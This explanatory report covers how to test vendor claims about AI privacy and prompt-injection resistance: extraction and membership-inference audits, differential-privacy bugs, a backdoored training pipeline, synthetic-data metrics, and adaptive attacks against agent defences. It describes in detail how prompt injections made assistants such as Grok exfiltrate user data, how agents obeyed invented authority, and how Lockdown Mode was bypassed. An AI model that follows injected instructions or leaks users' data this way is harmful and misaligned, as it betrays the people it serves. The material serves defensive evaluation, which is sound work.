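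A famous novel is easy to extract from a model because the web contains many copies of it, and repetition is the strongest influence on what a model memorises. Models can also reveal private details. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers sent an almost empty email template 5,000 times to GPT-J-6B, an older open model. The replies contained on average 374 different addresses from the emails of the energy company Enron, which were part of the model's training data. The researchers counted only addresses that appeared in those emails, because a model asked for an address almost always writes something that looks like one.

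How often a model reproduces its training data depends on whether someone is trying to extract it. In the lawsuit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's expert searched 20 million logged ChatGPT conversations and found 24 that reproduced the publishers' text word for word, Rijo reports. The publishers' experts found similarly low rates in the logs, but when they deliberately attacked the models with more than 250 million prompts, they extracted parts of up to 2.6 percent of the works at issue. Both sides' figures can be right. The logs support the limited claim that users almost never see copied text, but a single successful extraction disproves the claim that the model cannot repeat its training data.

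### False alarms in extraction tests

A tester can also claim too much. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that three leading models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a book after fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of texts. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this measurement is invalid. The measurement counted any match of five words, such as "two cups on the table", and the models produced about a hundred times as much text as the book contained. The prompts included detailed summaries of the passages, which could give away their wording. The study also had no negative control, such as a book that the models could not have seen. Cooper accepts that some of the longer matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. Cooper also co-wrote the study of the four chatbots, so the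 critic and the stricter standard come from the same research group, but the missing control is a clear flaw regardless.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, show how much a control can matter. They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54 percent of the passages from its training data, but also for 1.84 percent of comparable passages that it had never seen. About a quarter of the apparent extractions at that length were therefore predictable text. The researchers also searched for and found a prompt that made Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, produce a remark that a basketball player made in the 2026 NBA Finals, which shows that a determined enough search can make a model produce text it never learned.

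Their remedy is to score the suspected training passage and N similar passages that the model cannot have seen, and to calculate

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

If none of 99 unseen passages scores as high as the suspected one, the p-value is 1/100. A tester who claims memorisation only when the p-value is at most 1 percent will make that claim wrongly in at most 1 percent of such tests, provided the unseen passages are comparable to the suspected one.

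A failed extraction is not evidence that the model did not memorise the text. One study of the open model Llama 3.1 70B found that a 50-token passage from a book could show signs of memorisation even if the model's chance of producing it was only about 10⁻²¹. At a billion attempts per second, an attacker would need about 30,000 years on average to see such a passage once. It would then be true for practical purposes that the model "cannot repeat" the passage, but false to claim that the passage left no trace.

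### Telling whether a record was in the training data

A model can reveal that a record was in its training data without repeating any of the record's text. If the training data came from a cancer clinic's patients, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Attackers check whether a record was included using membership inference, which relies on models usually predicting their training examples better than new ones. The simplest attack scores how well the model predicts a record and classifies it as a training record if the score is above a fixed threshold.

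A single threshold for all records works badly, because standard form letters are easy for any model to predict and unusual letters are hard. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) therefore sets a separate threshold for each record, as explained in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024). The attacker trains substitute models on similar data, some with the record and some without, and fits a bell curve to the scores of each group. Suppose the scores average 4 with the record and 2 without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the real model scores 4.5, that score is e³, or about 20, times as likely if the record was in the training data than if it was not.

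Testers run the attack on records that they know were or were not in the training data. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of training records that the attack correctly identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other records that it wrongly labels as training records. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these two rates. An attack with 51 percent accuracy might do slightly better than chance on every record, or it might identify 4 percent of the training records with certainty, completely removing their privacy, and guess at random on all other records.

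### How to refute a claim of differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what any such attack can achieve. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set A of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ A) + δ.

In differential privacy, the parameter ε limits how much more likely one record can make a result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually satisfy this definition with DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence on every step of training and adds random noise.

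If ε and δ were both zero, adding or removing a record could not change the probability of any result. Adding and removing records one at a time can turn any dataset into any other, so the probabilities would be the same whatever data the developer used. A model with perfect privacy in this sense would have learned nothing from its data. A vendor of a useful model can therefore claim only that the privacy loss is bounded, with stated values of ε and δ.

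An auditor can test those values with membership inference. Let D contain a certain record and let D′ be the same dataset without it. Let A be the set of all finished models about which the attacker would say "this one trained on the record". P(M(D) ∈ A) is then the attack's true positive rate, and P(M(D′) ∈ A) is its false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ,

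and solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

The definition covers every set A, so this limit applies to every possible attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Suppose a vendor claims ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and an attack achieves a true positive rate of 10 percent with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. If the claim were true, the true positive rate could be at most e² × 0.1 percent + δ, or about 0.74 percent. The measured rates imply that ε is at least ln((0.1 − 10⁻⁵) / 0.001), or about 4.6, so the claim appears to be false.

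The auditor estimates the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) by training the model many times with the record and many times without it. The auditor must allow for sampling error in these estimates. A cautious calculation uses the lowest TPR and highest FPR consistent with the results at 95 percent confidence.

| Training runs with the record, and as many without | Correct detections | False alarms | Lower limit on ε |
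|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 3.9 |

Although the attack is equally good in every row, the auditor can refute the claim with a thousand runs of each kind but not with a hundred. With a hundred, even an attack that never made a mistake could not establish an ε above about 3.3. The auditor should also fix the attack's threshold in advance, because trying many thresholds and reporting the best one makes a false refutation more likely.

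Training many models for an audit is expensive. Pillutla, McMahan and colleagues (2023) note in *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* that a standard audit can require thousands to hundreds of thousands of models. They reduced the number by up to a factor of 16 in a simple case by planting many random canary records in each training run and testing for all of them. An outsider who can only send questions to a finished product cannot plant records in its training data, so this kind of audit needs the developer's cooperation.

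Even a true privacy guarantee can offer little protection if ε is large. With ε = 8, the formula would allow a TPR of 298 percent at an FPR of 0.1 percent, which sets no limit because a TPR can't exceed 100 percent. Aerni and colleagues mention that some deployments guarantee only about ε = 50. The guarantee also usually applies to one record rather than one person. For someone with five records in the data, ε is five times as large, so a claim of ε = 2 becomes ε = 10.

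### Weak attacks and flattering averages

A successful attack can show that ε is larger than the vendor claims, but a failed attack cannot show that ε is small, because a better one might succeed. Researchers at Meta ran two versions of LiRA on the same image classifier (Melis, Grange et al., 2025, *PrivacyGuard*). The stronger version used substitute models, some trained with each image and some without, and gave an estimated ε of 2.37. The weaker version used only models trained without the image and gave 1.11. An auditor who ran only the weaker attack would have found no evidence against a claim of ε = 2. The description of the classifier's training mentions no added noise. If none was added, ε had no guaranteed limit, and both figures mainly measure how good the attacks were.

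In 2024, Aerni and colleagues found that flawed tests had misled much of the research on privacy defences. They re-examined five defences whose inventors had supported their privacy claims with test results instead of a proof. The original tests used outdated attacks or attacks not adapted to the defence, and averaged the results over all records. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and targeted the most exposed records, they measured about ten times as much leakage.

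A deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame" illustrates the problem with averages. It announces whether one person was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. Evaluated over 50,000 records, it raises the attacker's true positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, so it passes the usual test even though it completely exposes that person. Adding more records that it doesn't expose would make it look even better.

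None of the five defences did as well as DP-SGD with so little noise that its mathematical guarantee was worthless. The five methods had looked attractive partly because their inventors had compared them with badly tuned versions of DP-SGD. The result does not mean that a worthless guarantee is good enough.

Practice has partly improved since then. Meta's PrivacyGuard, released in 2025, gives developers strong attacks and recent audit methods in one free package. However, its published demonstration still calculates success rates over all 50,000 images rather than for the most exposed ones. The tool also takes the top of the confidence interval as its final estimate of ε. That suits a developer who wants an early warning, but only the bottom of the interval could refute a vendor's claim. Research on copyright has moved further from averages. *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific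 books?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured 200 books one by one and found that some models had memorised a few of them entirely.

### Bugs in differential privacy software

A differential privacy proof applies to an algorithm, and a mistake in the code that implements the algorithm can invalidate the privacy guarantee. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations.

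One method is a grey-box audit, in which the tester can watch some of the program's internal steps. The tester first runs the program on a dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. The tester then removes or changes one record and runs the program again, but makes the noise-adding steps return the recorded outputs. Everything outside those steps should be identical in both runs. If the program takes a different path, private data has leaked into a part that should not depend on it.

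The tester also compares the inputs to the noise-adding steps in the two runs. The amount of noise a program needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that one record can change a result. In the researchers' demonstration, a program counts the records and doubles the count. It gets 6 with three records and 8 with four, so its sensitivity is 2, but the programmer has declared it as 1. The program therefore adds half the noise it should, and the real ε is twice the stated one. This test takes two quick runs, while an attack on the finished output might take thousands. A second version of the audit handles noise-adding steps that the tester does not trust by running each one many times by itself and estimating its ε.

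| Library | What was wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | It capped extreme values and then calculated with the uncapped data | One extreme record could change the result far more than the noise could hide |
| Synthcity | One combination of settings reduced the noise to zero | The program released the true value |
| Diffprivlib | It set the noise using only the lower end of a variable's range | Too little noise, or none if the lower end was zero |
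| MOSTLY AI | It ran two noisy steps on the same column and counted one | The real ε could be twice the reported one |
| Opacus | It used the exact number of training records, which should be secret | A leak that matters for small datasets |

Developers seem to have introduced another bug, in Private-PGM, when they moved the code from the original research project, where the value had been correct. Someone had reported a problem similar to the one in Opacus more than two years earlier, and it remained unfixed. The method also caught an error in SmartNoise SQL that made the privacy loss look larger than necessary, which reduced accuracy but did not expose anyone.

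The audit found no violations in the parts it tested of five libraries: OpenDP, Google Differential Privacy, JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy and PipelineDP. Finding no violation is weaker evidence than finding a bug, because the researchers tried only certain pairs of datasets and could have missed a failure that occurs once in ten thousand runs. They also stopped at the first bug in each program, so there may be more than the 13 they found. A vendor that tells a buyer "We use differential privacy" should also give the library's name and version, as well as ε and δ.

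### A model built to pass the audit

These tests look for accidental leaks of training data, but someone could also design a model to mislead them. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2025) describes a scenario with a malicious supplier of training software. A hospital downloads the software, runs it on patients' records in a secure room, and gives the public access to the finished model. The supplier never sees the records.

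The manipulated software makes the model memorise secret artificial examples as well as the real ones. The model's responses to the secret examples reveal which records were in the training data. On average, the supplier could identify more than 99 percent of the training records with a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1 percent, which would establish an ε of at least 6.9. The manipulation reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Under standard membership inference tests, the model appeared to leak about as much as an ordinary one, because those tests query the model on the real records and not on the secret examples.

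The attack works only if nobody inspects the software. Chen and Pattabiraman cite a survey in which most participants admitted to using other people's code without reading it, so this assumption is realistic for a small hospital, though perhaps not for a large AI company. A reviewer could find the manipulation by reading the training code, but one who only queried the finished model would have to guess the secret examples.

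### Anonymised and synthetic data

Removing names from training data changes what a model can reveal, but the model can still memorise the remaining text. If a clinic deletes a patient's name from a letter but keeps a mention that the patient is the mayor of a small town, anyone who extracts the letter from the model can identify the patient.

Some vendors go further and replace the real records with synthetic data, which are artificial records generated by a model trained on the real ones. They often support their privacy claims with distance to closest record (DCR), the distance from each synthetic record to the most similar real one. A DCR of zero means the synthetic record is an exact copy of a real one.

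*Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposed comparing the synthetic records with the training data and with an equally large set of real records that the vendor kept out of training. If about half the synthetic records are closer to the training data than to the held-out records, the generator has apparently not copied its training data. *The DCR Delusion* (2025), which criticizes the use of distance to closest record (DCR), says it is one of the most popular measures in both industry and research. Vendors often turn it into a pass-or-fail test by comparing the distances within which the closest 5 percent of records fall.

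These tests share the weakness of the "name and shame" example. Suppose a generator produces 10,000 synthetic patients, ten of whom are exact copies of real people with rare diseases. The share of records closer to the training data rises only from 50 to 50.05 percent, and the 5 percent mark, the 500th-smallest distance, barely changes. The version in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) divides the number of suspiciously close records by the number expected, which here gives about 1.02 instead of 1. The dataset would pass any reasonable version of the test while revealing ten people's medical records.

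The 2021 proposal warns against deleting exact copies before release. A random generator that runs for long enough will eventually produce every plausible combination of values. If one never appears, an observer can conclude that the vendor deleted it because it belonged to a real person.

A large DCR failure is still informative, since a dataset full of copies is not private. Testers can better support a claim of privacy by running membership inference attacks on the most unusual records or by checking a proof of differential privacy. The proof's guarantee depends on correct code, and the Synthcity and MOSTLY AI bugs were both in software for generating synthetic data.

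### Whether a vendor trained on particular data

"We do not train on your data" is the hardest of the four claims to check from outside. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership inference, the obvious test, cannot provide convincing evidence against a commercial model. An accuser has to show that the attack would rarely implicate a vendor that had not used the data. Measuring this false positive rate properly would require retraining the same model many times without the data. Outsiders know neither the full training data nor the procedure, and could not afford the retraining.

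Researchers have also tried to estimate the rate by comparing an older article with articles that appeared after the model's training ended, which the model cannot have seen. But newer articles mention new people and events, so a model may find them harder to predict even if it saw neither group. Choosing articles from just before and just after the end of training reduces this difference, but then the test doesn't cover older articles, and the model may not have seen the earlier group if the vendor collected that website months before training ended.

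Authors could also compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang's team explain the flaw in this test with an imaginary J. K. Rowling who picks her hero's name at random from a list that includes "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne". A model that was not trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because reviews, encyclopaedia articles and fan sites all mention the name. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book does not prove that the vendor trained it on the book.

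A canary avoids these problems if its owner chooses it at random before publication. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to an article, in a place where software will collect it but readers will not notice it. Later, the site measures how well the model predicts this number compared with the other possible numbers, and ranks them all. If the model never saw the number, the site's random choice had nothing to do with the model, and the number is equally likely to land at any rank. With |X| possible numbers, the chance that it lands among the top k is therefore at most

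FPR ≤ k / |X|.

If the real number ranks first among 1,000 candidates, the risk of a false accusation is at most 0.1 percent. Testers can calculate this without knowing how the vendor trained the model, but only if nobody quotes the number elsewhere, since the model might otherwise have learned it from another page.

Long passages extracted word for word are also convincing evidence, because a model is extremely unlikely to produce them by chance. The tester must check that the product is not looking the text up on the web while it answers. Watermarks are a third kind of evidence. The owner uses a secret random key to favour certain words slightly when generating a text, then looks for the same preference in the model's output. Earlier experiments detected this preference even when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked.

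Cooper and colleagues' matched comparison, proposed two years later, does not fully answer Zhang's objection. Their Wikipedia controls also date from after the model's training ended, and they acknowledge that testers can only do their best to find comparable passages. A vendor could reasonably dispute the match for a short passage and a closed model, but the dispute would hardly matter for a passage of several hundred words.

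A business customer could use the canary method by putting random numbers in the documents it sends to an AI vendor and testing the vendor's next model for them. However, commercial products often do not show the probabilities needed for the ranking, and a model may not retain a number it saw only once. The customer could fine-tune an open model on the same documents to measure how often the method detects canaries that were in the training data. Even if the detection rate is high, an ordinary rank in the vendor's model would not prove that the vendor didn't train on the documents, because it might have filtered out random-looking numbers first. To show that it kept its promise, the vendor would have to let an auditor inspect the training data and the systems that collect it.

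## Testing claims that an AI product resists prompt injection

The private data that an AI assistant can leak is often in the mailbox, files and conversations that the user lets it read, rather than in its model. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in material that the assistant will read, and the assistant may carry them out using the user's access. Developers of models and filters commonly support a claim to resist such attacks by reporting an attack success rate close to zero. How strongly that rate supports the claim depends mainly on how hard the testers tried to make the attacks succeed.

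### Private data, outside text and a way out

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction. If the assistant follows the instruction, it may look up private information and send it to the attacker in an email or web request, while the user sees only the summary.

Such a theft requires three conditions at once. Security specialists call the combination the "lethal trifecta".

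| Condition | Examples | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Emails, files, the current conversation | The attacker can distort an answer but has nothing to steal |
| Untrusted content | Web pages, incoming mail, shared documents | An outsider has no way to give the assistant instructions |
| A way to send data out | Opening web addresses, sending emails | The assistant may collect the data, but the attacker never receives it |

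An email assistant meets the first two conditions through the mailbox alone, because incoming mail is private and strangers can write it. It may meet the third later, without any change to the model, when the vendor adds web browsing or the user connects another app.

Prompt injection is easier to score than jailbreaking, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers from a model. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* that a prompt injection succeeds when the agent performs a specific harmful action, such as transferring money. A program can check for that action, whereas someone testing jailbreaks has to judge whether a piece of writing is harmful.

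### A fixed list that an undefended model can pass

The usual test runs a fixed list of known attack texts against a product and reports the share that succeed. It is cheap to run, and anyone can repeat it on a competing product. But developers can tune a defence to a public list, and a real attacker whose first attempt fails will look at the product's response and try something else.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran both kinds of test on the same defences. They used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent handles work such as email, chat channels and travel bookings. Each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's. The tester plants text in the data the agent will read, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

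The fixed test used one standard attack template. In the adaptive test, a second AI model generated attacks, received the agent's responses, and revised its more promising attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The table shows the success rates for six of the defences with two models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
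|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted every attack in the fixed test with no defence, so a vendor could have put a useless filter in front of it and truthfully advertised an attack success rate of zero. PromptGuard came close to being such a filter, since the adaptive attack succeeded in 75 percent of the scenarios with or without it. The undefended model works as a positive control, and the fixed test failed to detect that it was vulnerable.

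An adaptive rate of 90 percent means that in nine out of ten scenarios, the search eventually found an attack text that worked. It is not the share of all attack texts that work.

### Twelve defences that had looked almost perfect

The six defences in the table are among twelve that the team defeated. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve, although most developers had reported success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented the work at the 2026 USENIX Security conference.

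Two of the twelve defences mainly address jailbreaks. The others try to stop prompt injection in one of four ways. Some add wording to the prompt that emphasises the user's real request, and some train the model on earlier attacks. Others filter the text for signs of an attack, and the rest run a hidden check whose content the attacker is not supposed to know.

None of these approaches held up. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2 percent of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions. The adaptive search raised that rate to 96 percent. The attack worked in every case the team tried against StruQ, another trained defence. MELON, which relies on a hidden check, was tested with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. It failed in 76 percent of scenarios when the attacking program had no information about the defence, and in 95 percent when the program had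 details of how MELON worked. Secrecy therefore helped somewhat, but not enough for a vendor to base a promise on it.

Some of the filters also made the agent much less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 percent of its ordinary AgentDojo tasks without a defence but only 39 percent with PIGuard, the most resistant filter in the table. A filter that blocked all text would have a perfect security score, so a security score is of little use without the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

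The tests gave the attackers some advantages. The search received the filters' confidence scores, which a commercial service might not reveal. The researchers also deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken and did not try to measure how much computing power that would take. They write that a good evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They also think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. One of the filters they defeated, Model Armor, is a Google product, so the Google employees among them had no commercial reason to exaggerate its weakness.

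Zhan's team had reached a similar result in March 2025 with eight defences for AI agents. They used 100 test cases, half of which involved stealing data. A theft counted only if the agent retrieved the private data and sent it to the attacker. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. One agent, built on an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, had resisted 91 percent of the original attacks without any defence, but adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than half the time even when it had a defence.

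The same study tested a filter, a detector from the company Protect AI, which flagged 61 of the 100 original attacks. After the researchers adapted the attacks, it flagged one with the first agent and ten with the second. This study is weaker evidence about commercial products than the later one, because it used two small open models and gave the attacker full access to the inner workings of the agent and the defence. But Nasr's team also tested Protect AI's detector, with larger models and less access for the attacker, and their attacks succeeded 90 percent of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

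### A contest with more than 500 attackers

Nasr's team held an online contest in which more than 500 people competed for cash prizes, including $8,000 for the winner. The contestants wrote attack texts for AgentDojo scenarios. They had far less information than the automated search used, and did not know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was active.

The researchers could compare people with the automated search in 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. The comparison favours the humans because up to about 500 people attempted each scenario and the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search.

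Most individual submissions failed. The researchers published success rates for 30 challenges that had a defence. In 23 of them, fewer than 10 percent of submissions succeeded, and in three the rate rounded to zero. A vendor could accurately quote these rates to look secure, even though people as a group succeeded in every scenario the researchers compared.

The rates are also weak evidence of whether the defences helped. In 17 of the 30 challenges, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without it. This does not necessarily mean that the defences did harm, because participants decided how often to submit. A few persistent beginners could lower a rate, and a few experts who resubmitted a working attack could raise it.

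### What attackers learn from a failed attempt

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much attackers gain by seeing the result of each attempt. Three AI models attacked and defended against one another in 21 scenarios. In one scenario, the defending model drafts replies to customers and must never include a certain referral code. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds and kept all its earlier attempts in memory. The defending model started afresh each round, like a chatbot in a new session.

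| Defending model | Attacks that succeeded in the first round | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising when the researchers stopped, so the last column does not show the maximum. Jain and colleagues' abstract on the ICML conference website gives slightly higher figures, 8.3 to 19.0 percent, for the same number of contests.

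The later successes were less surprising than the zeros in the first round suggest. Each model resisted all 315 attacks, but that result is compatible with a success rate of nearly 1 percent per attempt, which could add up to 13 percent over 15 independent attempts. Still, repetition was apparently not the main cause of the later successes. In a separate experiment with three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who had just as many attempts but couldn't see that history won none.

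The researchers also saved 62 successful attacks and replayed them. The attacks succeeded in 67 percent of trials against the model they had originally worked against, but in only 12 percent against the other models. This helps explain why testing with a fixed list of attacks makes products look safer than they are, since most attacks on such a list were developed against a different model.

The results behind these averages vary widely between tasks. In a follow-up with 60 contests per model, Claude Opus 4.6 revealed a secret from its session in 30, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in three. When the attacker invented an authority to overrule the original task, Gemini complied 26 times and Opus never did. Although Opus did better overall, a company whose assistant handles passwords and one whose assistant scores job applications could sensibly choose different models.

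A defence can also stop some attacks and not others. The researchers added one paragraph telling the defending model to trust its original task over later text that contradicted it. The attacks' success rate across six scenarios fell from 41 to 26 percent. Attacks based on invented authority stopped working in two scenarios, but the secret leaked in 18 of 45 contests, the same number as before.

These results have limits. Most combinations of models and scenario had only five contests, and the defending models produced text for a program to check instead of using real tools. AI attackers may also refuse to write some attacks that a person would try. Vendors have since replaced these models, and the percentages do not apply to the newer ones.

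### Success as a curve

Such results are more informative when reported as a curve of S(k), the share of scenarios in which the attacker has succeeded at least once after k attempts. S(k) never falls as k increases. A single percentage is one point on this curve. For Gemini 2.5 Pro in Jain's test, S(1) is 1.0 percent and S(15) is 16.8 percent against the same attackers.

A buyer can see from the shape of the curve, but not from a single point, whether more attempts would help an attacker. In the tests by Nasr's team, the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, so running it longer would have gained little. Running it several times from different starting points might have gained more. Each kind of attacker has its own curve, and the people in the contest collectively reached 100 percent.

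Curves can also show the value of an imperfect defence. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search took a median of 13 queries to first succeed with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. Against GPT-5 Mini, the median was 58 with no defence and 110 with MELON. These medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so the real effort was somewhat greater. A defence that doubles or triples the work may discourage a casual attacker, but a program can send 110 queries in very little time.

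Limiting how often an attacker may try works poorly against prompt injection. Attackers can practise on their own account with the same product, where failures have little consequence, and publish only the version that works, so each victim faces a tested attack on the first attempt. One web page can also reach thousands of readers, so even an attack that works one time in a hundred could catch dozens.

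### Grok and the prepared web page

In August 2026, the security company Adversa AI reported a leak in xAI's chatbot Grok, a product that met all three conditions. *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked Grok to summarise a web page that the researchers had prepared. Grok followed instructions hidden in the page and sent the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and all of their prompts in that conversation to a server the researchers had chosen. The user did not have to click on anything and saw no warning. Adversa's title refers to "chat histories", but the test obtained prompts only from the current conversation.

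Adversa's own account gives no success rate. The AI Downside's blog post *Grok Can Leak Your Chat History to a Web Page* (2026) attributes to Adversa a success rate of roughly 40 percent over about 20 attempts since June. If that means 8 successes in 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 61 percent. xAI may also have changed the product during the weeks of testing. The figure is too imprecise for comparing Grok with a competitor, but a single success is enough to show that the leak was possible.

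Adversa says it told xAI on 3 June and that xAI acknowledged the report without giving details or a date for a fix. xAI did not answer two further messages in August, and the attack still worked on 19 August, the day before Adversa published. An acknowledgement does not confirm that a report is correct, so the finding depends on Adversa's word and a partly redacted video. Adversa withheld the attack text, which protects users but prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Adversa also sells a security platform for AI agents and advertises in its article that the platform stops this kind of attack.

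### Closing the way out

Adversa tells other companies that they can control what the software around the model is allowed to do, without having to fix the model itself. Jain's team found some support for this in an open competition where every participant used the same model. The attack success rate differed by 26.5 percentage points depending on the software participants built around it.

The most direct way to apply this idea is to remove one of the three conditions. An assistant that cannot send anything out cannot leak data, even if an attacker has completely fooled it. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting introduced for organisations in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) promised that the setting "deterministically disables" certain tools that an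 attacker could use to steal data. Web browsing, for example, would use only stored copies of pages, so that "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network".

The word "deterministically" is important because a disabled tool stays disabled whatever a text says, whereas a filter estimates whether the text is an attack and can be wrong. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, welcomed the restrictions because they do not depend on an AI system that an attack could subvert. But Willison also concluded that ChatGPT's ordinary settings do not robustly protect users from a determined data thief.

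To provide this protection, Lockdown Mode turns off ChatGPT's research and agent modes, stops it from downloading files, and may return out-of-date search results. OpenAI says the setting is not for everyone. Willison quotes the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, who considers the trade-off worthwhile for people at higher risk because of who they are or what they work on.

By the end of October, OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* stated that the setting "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen". It warned that injected text could still cause wrong answers, that the setting did not affect the coding tool Codex, and that company-managed accounts might still have connected apps switched on. Press coverage omitted some of these caveats. The summary at the top of The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* said the feature "blocks all connections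 to the internet and external services".

### The route that Lockdown Mode did not close

Researchers at the security company Check Point found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported on 5 November that an attacker could have stolen chat messages and shown users a fake update to trick them into installing malicious software. OpenAI had repaired the flaw on 18 September, before the public learned of it. Loupia (2026) writes in *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* that the theft required no click in the desktop app, and identifies the app as the older ChatGPT Classic. The headline of TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* mentions access to the "entire chat history", which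 is more than the other reports describe.

The flaw was in a feature that displays previews of web pages, not in the model or in web browsing. OpenAI's sentence about browsing may therefore have remained literally true even though data could leave by another route. Parameter Labs had described a different flaw in the same preview feature a week earlier, one that could let an attacker take over a user's account.

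Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel in the Code Execution* (2026) described a previously unnoticed path to the internet from the supposedly isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code. The path could have leaked users' messages and uploaded files. OpenAI closed it on 20 February, a week after announcing Lockdown Mode, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that criminals had used it.

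Whether the November disclosure refuted OpenAI's claim depends on which sentence counts as the claim. The help page lists "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" and "newly discovered techniques" among the remaining risks, and almost no test could disprove a promise with those exceptions. The statement that specific tools are off is more useful to a buyer, because a tester can check whether each one is off.

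The tester can run this check without clever attack texts by assuming that the attacker controls the model completely and asking whether any action still open to the model sends data to the outside. An app has a limited number of features, so this test can come much closer to being complete than one that tries out attack texts. However, it misses any feature that is not on the tester's list. A tester who checked only the tools that OpenAI named would have passed Lockdown Mode in August, because the preview feature was not among them. The tester has to build the list by inspecting the whole application and update it whenever the vendor adds a feature.

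### Making the plan before reading the text

Another design leaves the tools switched on but prevents outside text from deciding how the assistant uses them. Specialists call this "plan-then-execute", and the CaMeL system is one example. Suppose a user writes, "Email Anna the time of tomorrow's meeting." The system first uses that sentence alone to plan its steps, which are to look up the meeting, read the time, and send it to Anna. It then opens the calendar entry. If a stranger has hidden an instruction there to forward the user's mailbox, the system doesn't follow it, because forwarding the mailbox is not in the plan.

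The guarantee is that outside text cannot add an action, even if it completely fools the model that reads it. It doesn't ensure that the information is correct, so the hidden text could still make the assistant send Anna the wrong time. It could do more damage if the user had asked the assistant to write to whichever address appears in the calendar entry, because the attacker could then choose the recipient without changing the plan. Adversa's recommendations address this gap. The system should track where each piece of data came from, and buyers should ask whether it can refuse an action whose details come from outside content.

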